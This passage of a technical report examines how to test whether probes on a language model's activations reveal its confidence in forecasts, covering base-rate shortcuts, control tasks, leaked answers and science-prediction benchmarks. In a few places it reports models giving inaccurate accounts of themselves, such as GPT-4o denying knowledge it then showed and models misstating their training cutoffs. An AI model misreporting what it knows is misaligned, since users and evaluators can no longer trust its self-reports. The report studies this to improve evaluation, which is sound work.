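The first forecaster is perfectly calibrated but gives no information about the candidates. The second has a worse ECE because one of the five front-runners won, a rate of 20% rather than 10%. The second still has the better Brier score, because its gain in resolution outweighs its loss in reliability.

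The second forecaster's calibration error comes partly from using a single conclave. Only one cardinal can win, so the success rate among the five front-runners must be either 0% or 20%, never the forecast 10%. Over many conclaves, one of the front-runners might win half the time, and the same forecasts would be well calibrated. The effect can also occur with unrelated questions, as in an example by Rischel that Paleka and colleagues cite.

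Studies should report a probe's resolution or AUROC along with its ECE, since the probe may be better calibrated than stated confidence only because its predictions stay closer to the base rate.

The Brier score has a different bias, towards questions whose outcomes are most uncertain. Paleka and colleagues consider a test with 50 questions about events that happen half the time and 50 about events that happen 5% of the time. A forecaster who answers every rare-event question perfectly but knows only the base rate for the others scores about 0.125. A forecaster who knows only the base rate for the rare events, but lowers the score on the 50% questions from 0.25 to 0.15, gets a better (lower) score of about 0.10. If the person using the forecasts cares most about rare events, a pooled Brier score could lead them to choose the wrong readout.

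### Shortcuts in questions written from the news

The wording of a question can also reveal its likely answer. Paleka and colleagues tested this on questions that Dai, Teehan and Ren generated from news articles. They trained a version of DeBERTa, a small language model released in 2021, to predict the answers from the questions alone. The model was too old for its original training data to cover the events, and the researchers trained it only on questions from before the test period. They also balanced the yes/no questions so that always giving the same answer would be right 50% of the time.

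The weak classifier mentioned in the second section got more than 80% of the yes/no questions right. On questions with four options, where guessing would give 25%, its accuracy was as high as 80%. When the researchers regenerated the four-option questions with a newer model and better prompts, its accuracy was still 55%. On yes/no questions that people wrote for the forecasting platforms Metaculus and Manifold before the outcomes were known, its accuracy was only 55% and 59%, respectively.

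One cause is that news articles mostly report things that happened. For example, one question asks whether a body will be found inside a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024. Someone asked this in October 2024 should give it a probability close to zero, but someone who knows the question was written from a news article should answer "yes", because nobody would have thought to ask it otherwise. Paleka and colleagues estimate that more than 90% of the questions in this set are too specific for anyone to have asked in advance, although they acknowledge this judgment is subjective.

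A probe could learn the same shortcut, as described in the second section. An event probe could then be 80% accurate even if the model considered every one of these events unlikely. If the model usually answers "no" to oddly specific questions, a correctness probe could learn that those answers tend to be wrong. Either probe would seem to have found knowledge that the model failed to report.

The OpenForesight questions mostly ask for names, so the bias towards "yes" doesn't apply to them directly. Their wording may still indicate how hard they are, for instance by showing how many answers are plausible. Research questions have a similar problem, because journals publish more positive results than negative ones.

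### Controls for base rates

Several controls can show whether a readout does more than recognise the kind of question. They rule out different explanations:

| Control | What it rules out as the sole source of the score |
|---|---|
| A constant forecast | The model's overall accuracy |
| A topic-only forecast | Average differences between topics |
| A classifier that sees only the question text | Topic, wording and any difficulty visible in the text |
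| Scores within each topic | Differences between topics |
| Scores relative to a human crowd | What informed people already expected |
| Paired questions with opposite outcomes | Anything the two questions have in common |
| A test set with changed base rates | Rates that the readout learned from its training questions |

A topic-only forecast should take its rates from the probe's training questions, not from the test questions. Comparing its Brier score directly with the readout's can be misleading. In the sports and cryptocurrency example, the second readout would score worse than the topic-only forecast, at 0.22 against 0.20, even though it has information that topic rates lack. A better test is to add the log-odds of the topic's rate to the regression from the second section. If removing the internal readout then makes no difference on held-out questions, the readout adds nothing to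 the topic and the model's stated confidence.

The text classifier is a stricter test than topic rates. It should train on the full prompt, including any news articles, with the same correctness labels as the probe. If it predicts correctness as well as the probe does, the activations are unnecessary for that prediction. If the probe does better, the result is harder to interpret, because a large model's activations can represent a text in more detail than a small classifier can. An evaluator could check this by training a second probe on a different model's activations for the same prompts. If the second probe predicts the first model's errors equally well, the signal probably comes from the question and not from the first model's assessment of its own answer.

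For scores within topics, Hamill and Juras recommend calculating AUROC separately for each group and averaging the results, weighted by group size. This works only if the groups are large enough. An AUROC for Claude's eleven cryptocurrency answers, for example, would depend on just 28 pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer. Base rates can also vary within a broad group, since football and tennis questions may differ in difficulty. The narrowest possible group is several rollouts of a single question, a comparison missing from the probe study, as discussed in the third section.

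Paleka and colleagues suggest measuring a forecaster's edge over the human crowd. If the crowd gives an event a 95% chance, a readout gets no credit for 0.95, however accurate it turns out to be. This accounts for the difficulty of each question, not just the average for its topic. The comparison requires a crowd forecast made at the same time, which exists for most market questions but rarely for research claims.

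Paired questions are easiest to construct for yes/no events. The evaluator takes a question that resolved "yes" and changes a detail to make a near copy that resolved "no". If a model answers "no" to both, it is right once and wrong once, and a readout that responds only to the topic or style will give the same confidence for both answers. Paleka and colleagues regard this as an incomplete fix for questions written from the news, because the copies are as unnaturally specific as the originals. The invented details could also reveal which questions are copies.

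An evaluator can equalize the topics' base rates by removing answers. In the sports and cryptocurrency example, randomly removing 20 correct sports answers and 60 incorrect cryptocurrency answers leaves both topics at 50%. The AUROC of the topic-only readout then falls from 0.71 to 0.50, while the second readout's would be about 0.69. The evaluator can use the remaining answers to assess ranking but not calibration, because selecting answers by outcome would make even a perfect forecaster appear miscalibrated.

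Hamill and Juras advise evaluators to run a base-rate forecast through the scoring procedure first, whichever control they use. If that forecast appears to have skill, an uninformed probe could appear to have it too.

### Control tasks for probes

These controls concern the questions, but a probe can also succeed because it has enough capacity to memorise patterns in its training data. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, studied this with probes that read a word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. Such a probe might memorise that "table" is usually a noun. To measure how much a probe could memorise, they assigned each word a random part of speech that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. A probe can learn this control task only by identifying the word and remembering its label. They defined selectivity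 as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network with one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The two probes are equally accurate on the real task, but the neural network probe can learn arbitrary labels almost as well as real ones. So its accuracy is weaker evidence that the activations contain grammatical information in an accessible form.

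Sarfati and colleagues used a different kind of control, shuffling the labels so that there was no consistent pattern to memorise. Fully random labels also remove any differences in accuracy between topics, so this control can't measure how much those differences contribute to the real score.

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes controls that come closer to what a forecasting study needs. Its probes predict whether a hidden state (a set of activations) taken from a model's written reasoning will help the model reach the right answer directly. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting a state's position. One control gives all states at a position the same random label, which tests how well a probe can recognise the position. Another shuffles the real labels among states at the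 same position, which preserves each position's success rate but breaks any link between labels and individual states. At the layers the paper focuses on, all 50 probes trained on the real labels beat this second control, by an average AUROC of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for the other.

The second control would work equally well with topics in place of positions. In the sports and cryptocurrency example, shuffling the labels within each topic would still leave 60 correct sports answers and 20 correct cryptocurrency answers, so a probe trained on the shuffled labels could reach an AUROC of 0.71 by recognising the topic. Only the real probe's margin above 0.71 would be evidence that it distinguishes correct from incorrect answers within a topic.

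*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that Hewitt and Liang's control task looks nothing like natural language. In English, "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same label, so the ideal probe simply memorises each word's label. The same objection would apply to assigning random labels to a dozen topics. Most probes could probably learn those labels, but this would not show that they rely on topics when predicting correctness. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of models, still presents control tasks as a baseline for probe accuracy, but it takes low selectivity to mean only that one cannot tell whether the probe exploited irrelevant features.

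### When using base rates is legitimate

A good forecaster should use base rates. Someone estimating the chance of a very large earthquake next year, for example, should consider how many there were in the last century. The best forecast uses all the available information, including the topic. In the sports and cryptocurrency example, the readout that ignored the topic had a worse Brier score than the one that used both sources of information. Relying on base rates is therefore a fault only if someone claims that the readout tracks the individual case.

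Sarfati and colleagues describe overconfidence as a failure of self-report rather than self-knowledge. If their probe mostly reflected the model's average accuracy on different kinds of questions, it could still be useful, but a table of past results would give much the same information. The model might internally register "this is the kind of question I get wrong", which would be a modest form of self-knowledge. But the probe's success alone would not be evidence for this, because a text classifier trained on the model's past answers could make the same prediction.

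Whether the distinction matters depends on which answers a person is choosing between. Someone who can rely on only half of the 200 answers in the example would benefit from the topic-only readout, which would select the sports answers and raise accuracy from 40% to 60%. But if all the answers are about cryptocurrency, this readout gives no reason to prefer any of them, and accuracy stays at 20%. The readout that distinguishes individual answers would raise it to 30%. Someone deciding which of an AI system's research claims to check first is in the second situation when the claims are all about a single subject, as they may often be.

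Base rates can also differ between sources of questions, as they did when rescaling made Qwen3-32B's stated confidence worse on Kalshi questions. A probe that has learned average accuracies from one source can fail on another in the same way, even if it identifies every topic correctly.

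## Whether the answers had already reached the model

A readout can pass every control for base rates and still score well because the model has seen the answers. Xu and colleagues distinguish feature leakage, which comes through the input (for example, a search result that reports the outcome), from parametric leakage, which comes through the training data and is stored in the weights. The evaluator's choice of questions can also reveal answers, even if the model never sees any text about the outcome. A safeguard against one of these routes usually doesn't block the others.

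### Cutoff dates and release dates

Developers publish a training cutoff to tell users when a model's knowledge becomes unreliable. Paleka and colleagues warn that the model may still have seen later material. The date may apply only to pretraining, the first stage of training on general text. Later stages use newer material, such as people's ratings of the model's answers, which can contain a little news from after the cutoff. Some developers, such as Mistral, give no explicit date.

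The August 2024 version of GPT-4o has a documented training cutoff of October 2023. When Paleka and colleagues asked it when Presidents Biden and Xi met in 2023, it answered that there was no public record of a meeting. They then added a system prompt (instructions placed before the conversation) that gave its cutoff as November 2023, and the model gave the correct date, 15 November, which had become public only on 8 November. The researchers acknowledge that the model may have guessed, because the press had discussed a November visit in October. If it did not guess, a model's answer that it has no record of an event is poor evidence that the event is missing from its training data.

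System prompts can also leak information directly. Anthropic's system prompt for Claude.ai reportedly mentioned Donald Trump's inauguration on 20 January 2025, although the model's cutoff was November 2024.

Asking a model for its training cutoff is also unreliable. *LLMLagBench* (2025) compares the cutoffs that developers and models state with the dates at which the models' knowledge of events declines. A March 2025 version of DeepSeek-V3 gave its cutoff as September 2023, but the benchmark estimated it as July 2024. An evaluator who trusted the model's answer would have wrongly assumed that it hadn't learned about events from the ten months in between.

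A model's verb tenses give a better estimate of its training cutoff. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) tested models on fragments such as "In 2024 there" and looked for the first year after which "is" or "will" became more likely than "was". Across 13 models that had only been pretrained, that year differed from the pretraining cutoff by about 10 months on average. This is useful if a developer gives no date, but it is too coarse to determine whether the answer to a question from a particular month was in the training data. When models were told that it was a different year, the year they named changed in 94.6% of cases, but the year implied by their verb tenses changed in only 1.7%. This is another reason not to rely on an instruction to answer as of an earlier date.

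A model's knowledge may not have a sharp cutoff. *Lüshi-1840* (2026) is a language model for classical Chinese whose training collection ends at 1840. Its predictions of chronicles, measured relative to a modern model's, got gradually worse for later years. The decline began before 1840 because the court chronicles that dominate its later training material end in 1820.

Paleka and colleagues recommend using the release date as a strict upper bound on the training cutoff. Text can influence a model's weights only during training, and the training of a fixed set of weights ends before their release. An event that nobody could have known about until after the release therefore cannot have influenced those weights, whatever cutoff the developer reports. Anyone can verify that open weights have stayed the same, but evaluators of closed models have to trust the developer's version names.

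A model's release date limits only what its released weights can contain. Answers can still reach the model through a later system prompt, a search result or further training. For EF-8B, the release date of Qwen3 therefore rules out leakage only in the base model. Eternis's own training could have added later news, depending on the data it used. The news articles behind the OpenForesight training questions end in April 2025, which is reassuring.

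An easier rule is to leave a few months between the stated cutoff and the first question. Paleka and colleagues think this might be enough in practice, but they note that cutoffs are moving closer to release dates, so the rule saves less and less time.

### Search results and the choice of questions

Many forecasting systems search the web. In a backtest, the evaluator has to restrict the search to pages from before the forecast date, and search engines do this badly. When Paleka and colleagues searched for the Japanese organisation Nihon Hidankyo and limited the results to January to September 2024, they got a page dated 14 January 2024 that highlighted its Nobel Peace Prize, which the Nobel committee didn't announce until October.

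In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) measured how often date-filtered searches return pages with information from after the cutoff date. For each of 393 resolved Metaculus questions, they searched with date filters for pages from before the question opened. A language model then graded each page for later information.

| Share of questions with at least one page that | Google | DuckDuckGo |
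|---|---|---|
| reveals the answer | 41% | 55% |
| reveals the answer or allows a strong inference | 71% | 81% |

The grades exactly matched human grades on only 76% of a sample of pages, but the examples of leaks are clear. One question from 2021 asked whether North Korea would launch another intercontinental missile before 2024. The search returned a missile database first published in 2017 but updated through 2023, and a 2016 article with a "related articles" box that mentioned a launch in December 2023. Another page was labeled as last updated in 2020 but reported that Finland had joined NATO in 2023. A page can also leak an answer by leaving something out. For a question on whether the United States and Iran would go to war by 2024, the search found a timeline of their conflict that ran to 2025 and mentioned no war.

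These leaks can account for nearly all the benefit of searching. El Lahib and colleagues gave the model gpt-oss-120b 93 yes/no questions from 2025, each with at least one page that revealed the answer. Its Brier score was 0.244 without any pages, 0.242 with only the clean pages, and 0.108 with the pages that gave strong clues or the answer. The researchers chose questions with severe leaks, so the average effect on a backtest would be smaller.

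Removing pages that reveal the answer only partly solves the problem. Paleka and colleagues point out that an article may have supported the wrong outcome before its author updated it. A real forecaster would have read the misleading version, but the filter removes the article, which makes the backtest too easy. The ranking of search results can also leak information. A search for "wuhan" limited to pages from before December 2018 prominently returned the city's Institute of Virology, which became famous only during the COVID-19 pandemic. Frozen copies of the web from the right date avoid the problem of updated pages, but a modern search engine may still rank those copies using later information.

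The choice of questions can leak answers even if the model has seen no text about the outcome, as with the question about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100. Leaving questions out can also leak answers. Suppose a company shuts down in early 2025. A forecaster in 2024 could reasonably have been asked for its revenue in the third quarter of 2025, and the correct answer would be zero. But a system that writes questions from 2025 news will rarely produce this question, because journalists have stopped covering the company. It is therefore safe to assume that every company mentioned in such a backtest has survived.

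### Why recency looks like leakage

A common check for parametric leakage is to compare a model's scores on questions from before and after its cutoff. If the model does much better on the earlier questions, the evaluator concludes that it remembered the answers. Zhang and Stadie (2026) argue in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* that this check is uninformative, because models legitimately know more about times near their cutoff. For instance, a model with a December cutoff knows how a negotiation stood in December, which helps more with a question about January than with one about July. Zhang and Stadie call this advantage recency.

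The researchers tested five models on ForecastBench market questions that resolved at least 30 days after each model's documented cutoff. They split each model's questions at the median resolution date and compared its Brier score with the human crowd's in each half. Relative to the crowd, GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.6 and GPT-5.5 all did significantly better on the older half, by 0.044 to 0.061. The standard check would have flagged all four for leakage on questions they could not have memorised. The fifth model, MiniMax-M3, had the latest cutoff and therefore the shortest span of questions, and its gap between halves was 0.017. When the researchers limited all five models to that span, from March to July 2026, every gap was between 0.001 and 0.017 and none was significant.

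This result supports the documented cutoffs less strongly than Zhang and Stadie suggest. GPT-5's documented cutoff is September 2024. If its training data had included some events from the following months, starting the comparison in March 2026 would have removed the questions about those events, and the gap would still have disappeared. Counting only questions that resolved after each model's release would be a better test.

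Their theoretical argument does not depend on these dates. Let $m$ be a model's observed average squared error on questions from before its cutoff, $m_0$ the error it would have made using only legitimate information, and $L$ the reduction due to leakage:

$$m = m_0 - L, \qquad L \ge 0.$$

A backtest measures only $m$, the score with any leakage included. Suppose a model's Brier score is 0.15 before its cutoff and 0.20 after it. There may have been no leakage, and the model may have scored better before the cutoff because its knowledge of that period was fresh. Or the score without leakage may be 0.20 in both periods, and leakage lowered the earlier one by 0.05. Since a squared error can be as high as 1, $L$, the amount by which leakage lowered the score, could be anywhere from 0 to 0.85. Testing more questions would make the 0.15 more precise but would not narrow this range. For the same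 reason, equal scores before and after the cutoff do not show that a backtest is free of leakage.

### How much a partial memory is worth

A model does not have to remember an outcome fully to benefit from it. Zhang and Stadie assume that leaked information moves the honest forecast $P_{\text{hon}}$ a fraction $w$ of the way towards the outcome $Y$, which is 1 for yes and 0 for no:

$$P = (1-w)\,P_{\text{hon}} + wY.$$

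Subtracting $Y$ from both sides gives the remaining error, $P - Y = (1-w)(P_{\text{hon}} - Y)$. If $b_0 = (P_{\text{hon}} - Y)^2$ is the honest squared error, the new one is $(1-w)^2 b_0$. The saving is therefore

$$b_0 - (1-w)^2 b_0 = w(2-w)\,b_0.$$

If a model would forecast 0.3 without knowing the outcome, and the event happens, its squared error is 0.7² = 0.49. Giving the remembered outcome a weight of $w = 0.5$ raises the forecast to 0.65 and lowers the error to 0.35² = 0.1225, a reduction of three quarters.

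| $w$ | Forecast | Squared error | Share of error removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.490 | 0% |
| 0.1 | 0.37 | 0.397 | 19% |
| 0.3 | 0.51 | 0.240 | 51% |
| 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.123 | 75% |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.000 | 100% |

*Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* independently reaches the same quadratic form, in which the fraction is the product of how much the model has memorised and how much of that it uses in its forecast.

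The saving also depends on $b_0$. If the forecast without leakage had been 0.9 for an event that happened, its error would have been 0.01, and even perfect recall could have saved no more than that. Leakage therefore matters most for surprising outcomes that the training text covered well, and the average rate of contamination is a poor guide to its effect on the score. The formula does not account for misleading leaks, such as an early report that turned out to be false.

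### Planting leaks in twin models

Nobody knows which outcomes a commercial model has memorised, so Zhang and Stadie created a test case where they knew. They trained two copies of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B-Base on the same 95 million tokens, mostly Wikipedia text. They mixed in news-style documents about 988 forecasting questions that had resolved before April 2026. The documents stated the outcomes for one copy and omitted them for the other, but were otherwise identical, so both received the same background information. The researchers randomly assigned each question 0, 1, 4, 16 or 64 documents. They had excluded questions that the original model already answered correctly with high confidence.

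The twins' Brier scores were practically the same at a dose of zero, with a difference of −0.003. The twin that saw the outcomes gained an advantage of about 0.01 with one document, about 0.04 with 16, and 0.063 with 64. The twin that never saw an outcome beat the original model by 0.036 on these topics, so legitimate background knowledge can evidently improve a score as much as a moderate leak.

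The formula predicted the advantage fairly well. The researchers estimated $w$ from how far the forecasts moved, which gave values from 0.23 to 0.42 depending on the dose. They then predicted the advantage in each of five groups of questions, sorted by honest error. At a dose of 64, the observed advantage rose from 0.010 in the easiest group to 0.128 in the hardest. Across the two highest doses, 7 of the 10 predictions fell within the confidence interval of the observed advantage. The largest miss was in the hardest group, where the prediction was too high because the model used the leaked outcomes less.

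This result comes from one model with a light form of additional training, and real news about an event is more varied than the planted documents. But Zhang and Stadie found a similar pattern in data from Hubble, a set of models that other researchers had trained from scratch on text with test questions inserted. Sixteen copies of a question raised accuracy by about 21 percentage points, and 256 copies raised it by 40.

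### Measuring leakage with an outside reference

Because the backtest alone cannot separate $m_0$ from $L$, an evaluator needs information from elsewhere. Zhang and Stadie propose two estimators.

One way to detect leakage, regression discontinuity, uses a known training cutoff. Without leakage, the model's error should rise gradually for questions resolved later. Memorised outcomes stop at the cutoff, so a sudden rise in error at that date indicates leakage. Another method, difference-in-differences, compares the audited model with a similar one known not to have seen the answers. Suppose the audited model's Brier score goes from 0.15 before its cutoff to 0.20 after it, while the other model's goes from 0.18 to 0.21 on the same questions. Recency accounts for 0.03 of the audited model's change, which leaves 0.02 for leakage and gives an adjusted score of 0.17 for the earlier period. This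 method works only if recency affects both models equally.

The twins provided a check on the first estimator, which gave a jump of 0.052 for the copy that had seen the outcomes, 0.012 for its twin and −0.014 at a date without planted leaks. But seeing the outcomes had actually improved scores by only 0.024 on average. Much of the excess arose because 83% of the planted outcomes were "no", which made the model lean towards "no" on everything, including later questions, where "yes" was more common. This worsened its scores after the cutoff and so enlarged the jump.

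A jump can also be too small, because text about events just before a cutoff may not have reached the training data yet. The gradual decline in the *Lüshi-1840* experiment shows that a sudden change can become gradual when the amount of text tapers off. The absence of a jump is therefore weak evidence that the answers had not reached the model.

With GPT-5 as the clean reference, the estimators found no significant leakage at the tested date in any of five deployed models, although all five had seemed to do better on earlier questions, which the standard check would suggest was leakage. These tests could reliably detect only effects of about 0.05 to 0.10 or larger. The estimates also depend on the reference model. With the much weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo as the reference, the estimate for the main target, Qwen3.5, rose to 0.055, because a weak model gains little from recency and too much of the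 change is then counted as leakage.

Zhang and Stadie did find a signal of leakage for GPT-5.5. ForecastBench keeps the forecasts that models submitted before questions resolved, which cannot contain leaked outcomes. They compared GPT-5.5's retrospective forecasts with archived ones from its relatives GPT-5 Mini and GPT-5.1. GPT-5.5's advantage dropped by 0.078 (95% confidence interval 0.057 to 0.124) at its documented cutoff in December 2025. This estimate uses 60 questions from the 90 days before the cutoff and 339 from the 90 days after.

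The researchers call this "a contamination footprint, not an accusation", and there are several reasons for caution. The archived forecasts had different time horizons. Restricting the range of horizons raised the estimate to 0.108, but the researchers adopted the restriction only after noticing the imbalance. Jumps of up to 0.048 also appeared at dates that were not cutoffs. A comparison with two other models gave an estimate of only 0.034, which was not significant, though those models may have memorised some of the same outcomes. The main estimate also depends on the documented cutoff being accurate to within about a month.

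Even if the signal is real, it concerns questions from before GPT-5.5's cutoff, where some memorisation is expected. It does not suggest that the model knew the answers to later questions.

### What leaked answers do to a probe test

Cheang and colleagues found that activations mainly reflect recall, which is a particular concern if answers have leaked. A probe that detects recall will then give high confidence to the remembered answers, and the outcomes will seem to justify that confidence.

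Suppose a model has memorized the outcomes of 40 questions on a 200-question test and answers all 40 correctly. It is right on 30% of the other 160, and nothing in its activations distinguishes those right answers from the wrong ones. A probe that detects only recall assigns a probability of 1.0 to the memorized answers and 0.3 to the rest. Its calibration error is zero and its AUROC is 0.73, close to the figures for the real forecasting probes. On questions resolved after the model's release, the model has no memorized outcomes to recall, so the probe assigns 0.3 to every answer and its AUROC falls to 0.5.

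Partial memories can also distort the comparison with stated confidence by making the model underconfident. Imagine 100 yes/no questions on which the model's honest forecast would be 0.7, and 70 of the events happen. With $w = 0.5$, the model states 0.85 for those 70 and 0.35 for the other 30. The AUROC rises from 0.5 to 1, but the ECE also rises, from 0 to 0.21, because events at 0.85 always happen and events at 0.35 never do. A probe trained on such leaked questions could learn the right scale and seem to correct the model's poor self-report. In practice, honest forecasts vary and models tend to be overconfident, which hides this effect. Zhang and Stadie tried to detect leakage from this underconfidence, but their method worked on the twins only after they corrected for overconfidence, and the correction was not stable on real data.

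Researchers usually train probes on older questions because more of them have resolved, but a model is also most likely to remember the answers to these questions. Qwen3 could have seen many of the answers to the OpenForesight training questions, so a probe trained on them could learn to detect recall. But recall in the base model cannot explain how well EF-8B's probe did on the main test set, because every question in that set resolved after Qwen3 was released.

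*Identity or Evidence?* (2026) asked a model to recall the record of which programmes in a life-science benchmark had advanced in clinical testing, with the option of answering "unknown". The model gave a definite answer for 238 of 286 cases and was right on 83.6% of them. When asked to predict the outcomes of the same 238 cases, it was right on 84.9%, and the two sets of answers agreed 93.7% of the time. Some of the "recalled" answers may have been guesses, but the model's figures for the number of programmes also tracked the database's counts (rank correlation 0.65), which suggests that it had some real memory of the record.

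An evaluator could drop every forecasting question whose outcome the model can recall. But as the GPT-4o example shows, a model may fail to report something that still affects its forecasts. The evaluator could also apply the discontinuity test to the probe's advantage over stated confidence. If that advantage shrinks suddenly at the model's training cutoff, the probe was probably detecting recall.

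### Whether activations show what a model has seen

A more direct method would be to read from the activations whether the model had already seen an outcome. Some evidence suggests that activations carry this kind of information. In *Fresh in memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) trained Llama-3.2-1B on six batches of facts, one after another. The facts were about famous people but used invented names, so that the model could not rely on what it already knew. Linear probes then distinguished names in the first batch from names in the last with about 90% accuracy, including names not used to train the probes.

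The direction that separated names the model had seen from names it had never seen also put the six batches in the order of training. Training on an old batch again moved it to the "recent" end, and more repetitions moved a batch further toward that end. When the researchers checked, the model's confidence did not seem to explain the effect. So activations can reveal whether a model has trained on a subject and roughly how recently. A confidence probe could learn to use this information wherever familiar subjects tend to get correct answers.

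Detecting when a model was trained on a text is different from knowing when an event happened. When the researchers mixed all six batches from the start, the probes performed at chance. Developers generally mix text from many years in pretraining, so the order of training may not match the order of events.

van Adrichem and colleagues looked at calendar time more directly. In the model OLMo2-7B, they found a single direction in the activations that controls whether a sentence about a given year continues in the past or the future tense. When they replaced the value along that direction with the value from a prompt about another year, the tense changed accordingly. This is a real separation of past from future, but it depends on the year in the prompt. In the early layers, values taken from four-digit numbers that were not dates worked more than 90% of the time. The direction may therefore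 say nothing about an event whose description contains no date. Tests based on the models' factual knowledge, including knowledge of specific events, did not recover the current year cleanly.

Neither study trained a probe on real events from before and after a model's cutoff. Such a probe could easily succeed by relying on dates or on names that had only recently entered the news. *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026) reports a probe that distinguished three types of reasoning with 100% accuracy, but shows that differences in task format entirely explained the result. To check for a similar problem, an evaluator could run the same questions through several models with different cutoffs. The boundary the probes draw between past and future events should move with each model's cutoff if they detect what the model has seen, and stay in the same place if they rely on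 wording. An evaluator could then add the score from a probe that passed this test to the regression from the second section and see whether the confidence probe still improved the predictions.

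## Later-published research findings as an answer key

An evaluator can test a model's confidence only on questions whose answers eventually become known. For research claims, the scientific literature is the most plentiful source of answers. The evaluator takes a paper published after the model's training cutoff, hides the results, asks the model to predict them, and checks the predictions against the paper. Most such studies test whether models predict better than scientists, and only some measure confidence. No known study reads a frozen model's activations on these questions, although one may exist.

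### Recognising the real result

In *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*, Luo, Rechardt and colleagues (2024) built a test called BrainBench from abstracts published in the *Journal of Neuroscience* in 2023. Each test case pairs a real abstract with a copy that changes the results but keeps the background and methods. For example, the copy might swap the roles of two brain regions. Neuroscientists wrote 200 of the altered copies and GPT-4 wrote another 100. On the human-written cases, 15 models picked the original 81.4% of the time on average, compared with 63.4% for 171 neuroscientists and 50% for random guessing.

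The models did not answer in words. The researchers computed the perplexity of each version, which measures how surprising a text is to the model:

$$\text{PPL}(X) = \exp\Bigl(-\frac{1}{t}\sum_i \log p(x_i \mid x_{<i})\Bigr),$$

where $p(x_i \mid x_{<i})$ is the probability that the model gives to token $i$ after reading the earlier ones, and $t$ is the length of the text. They counted the version with the lower perplexity as the model's choice and the gap between the two perplexities as its confidence. This measure comes from output probabilities, so it is neither stated confidence nor a readout of activations.

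Every model was more accurate when the perplexity gap was larger, so Luo and colleagues call the models calibrated. In this report's terms, the models showed discrimination but not calibration, because a perplexity gap is not a probability.

Leaked answers probably do not explain the scores. The researchers' statistical check for memorisation is weak evidence, because it gave similar values for papers known to be in a model's training data and papers known to be absent. But they also trained small models from scratch on neuroscience papers from 2002 to 2022. The smallest, with 124 million parameters, scored 63%, about the same as the experts, and one with 774 million scored 72%. Galactica, released in November 2022, also beat the experts, although preprints of some of the test papers may have existed by then.

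It is less clear what skill the test measures. Researchers wrote each abstract's background after they knew the result, so the opening sentences may hint at it. Models did much worse when they saw only the altered sentences, which shows they used the rest of the abstract, but the rest includes any such hints as well as the methods. *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024) found that models trained on reversed text also excelled at BrainBench, so a high score evidently doesn't require a model to read about an experiment in the normal word order and work out what will happen.

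### Predicting which AI method wins

A harder test is to predict which of two methods will do better without seeing results for either. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, collected pairs of competing methods from AI conference papers, such as two ways of getting a model to ignore its safety training. The correct answer is the method that won on most of the paper's benchmarks. In each of the 1,585 test pairs, at least one method appeared after 1 June 2024, the documented cutoff of GPT-4.1. GPT-4.1, fine-tuned on 6,000 older pairs and given summaries of earlier papers in its prompt, was right on 77% of the test pairs. On 45 pairs about language processing, the system got 29 right, while a majority vote of five researchers got 22.

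Without fine-tuning, GPT-4.1 scored about 52%, which Wen and colleagues describe as no better than random guessing. However, they asked about each pair twice, with the methods in opposite orders, and counted inconsistent answers as wrong. A model that guessed independently each time would score only 25%, so a score of 52% could reflect some relevant knowledge. The study has no results on confidence, although agreement between the answers in the two orders would have been a simple measure of it.

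A new method usually beats the older ones in its own paper, so a model could do well by always choosing the newer method. The system's accuracy was similar whether the newer or the older method won, so this shortcut can't be the main reason for its accuracy. Less obvious shortcuts may still contribute. The researchers had a language model propose traits that winning methods might share, such as being more specialised, and kept 289. Accuracy averaged 81.3% on pairs where the trait pointed to the winner and 68.5% on the others.

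### Confidence in predicted experiments

*SciPredict* measures stated confidence directly. Sehwag, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *SciPredict*, had specialists write 405 questions about experiments in physics, chemistry and biology, based on papers published after 31 March 2025. Fifteen models and a separate group of experts predicted the outcomes. They also rated, from 1 to 5, their confidence and how feasible it was to predict the outcome without running the experiment. The models were right on 14% to 26% of the questions and the experts on about 20%. (Some of the models came out well after March 2025, but such low scores suggest that few answers had leaked.)

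The experts had a much better idea than the models of which predictions to trust. The experts' accuracy rose from about 5% on the outcomes they rated least predictable to about 80% on those they rated most predictable. The models' accuracy stayed near 20% however predictable they rated the outcome.

Models were also more accurate on questions that the experts considered feasible, though the models' own ratings did not reflect this. A probe trained on such questions might therefore easily beat stated confidence by detecting how predictable the experiment is, but a classifier given only the question might do equally well. Part of the signal could simply be the question's format, since models generally did better on multiple-choice questions than on numerical ones.

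*Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that calibration can differ sharply between two types of question about the same advances. Its test, CUSP, covers 4,760 advances from January 2024 to March 2026, drawn from leading journals, prominent AI papers and benchmark leaderboards. Yes/no questions ask whether an advance will happen by a certain date, and multiple-choice questions ask which method will achieve it. The table gives results for advances after each model's cutoff.

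| Question type | Accuracy of six models | Chance | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which method | 43% to 79% | 25% | 0.022 and 0.033 for two models, at least 0.2 for the others |
| Whether it will happen | 45% to 53% | 50% | 0.16 to 0.31 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 were the only two models that were well calibrated on the first type of question, and both were overconfident on the second. A readout's calibration on one kind of research question is therefore a poor guide to its calibration on another.

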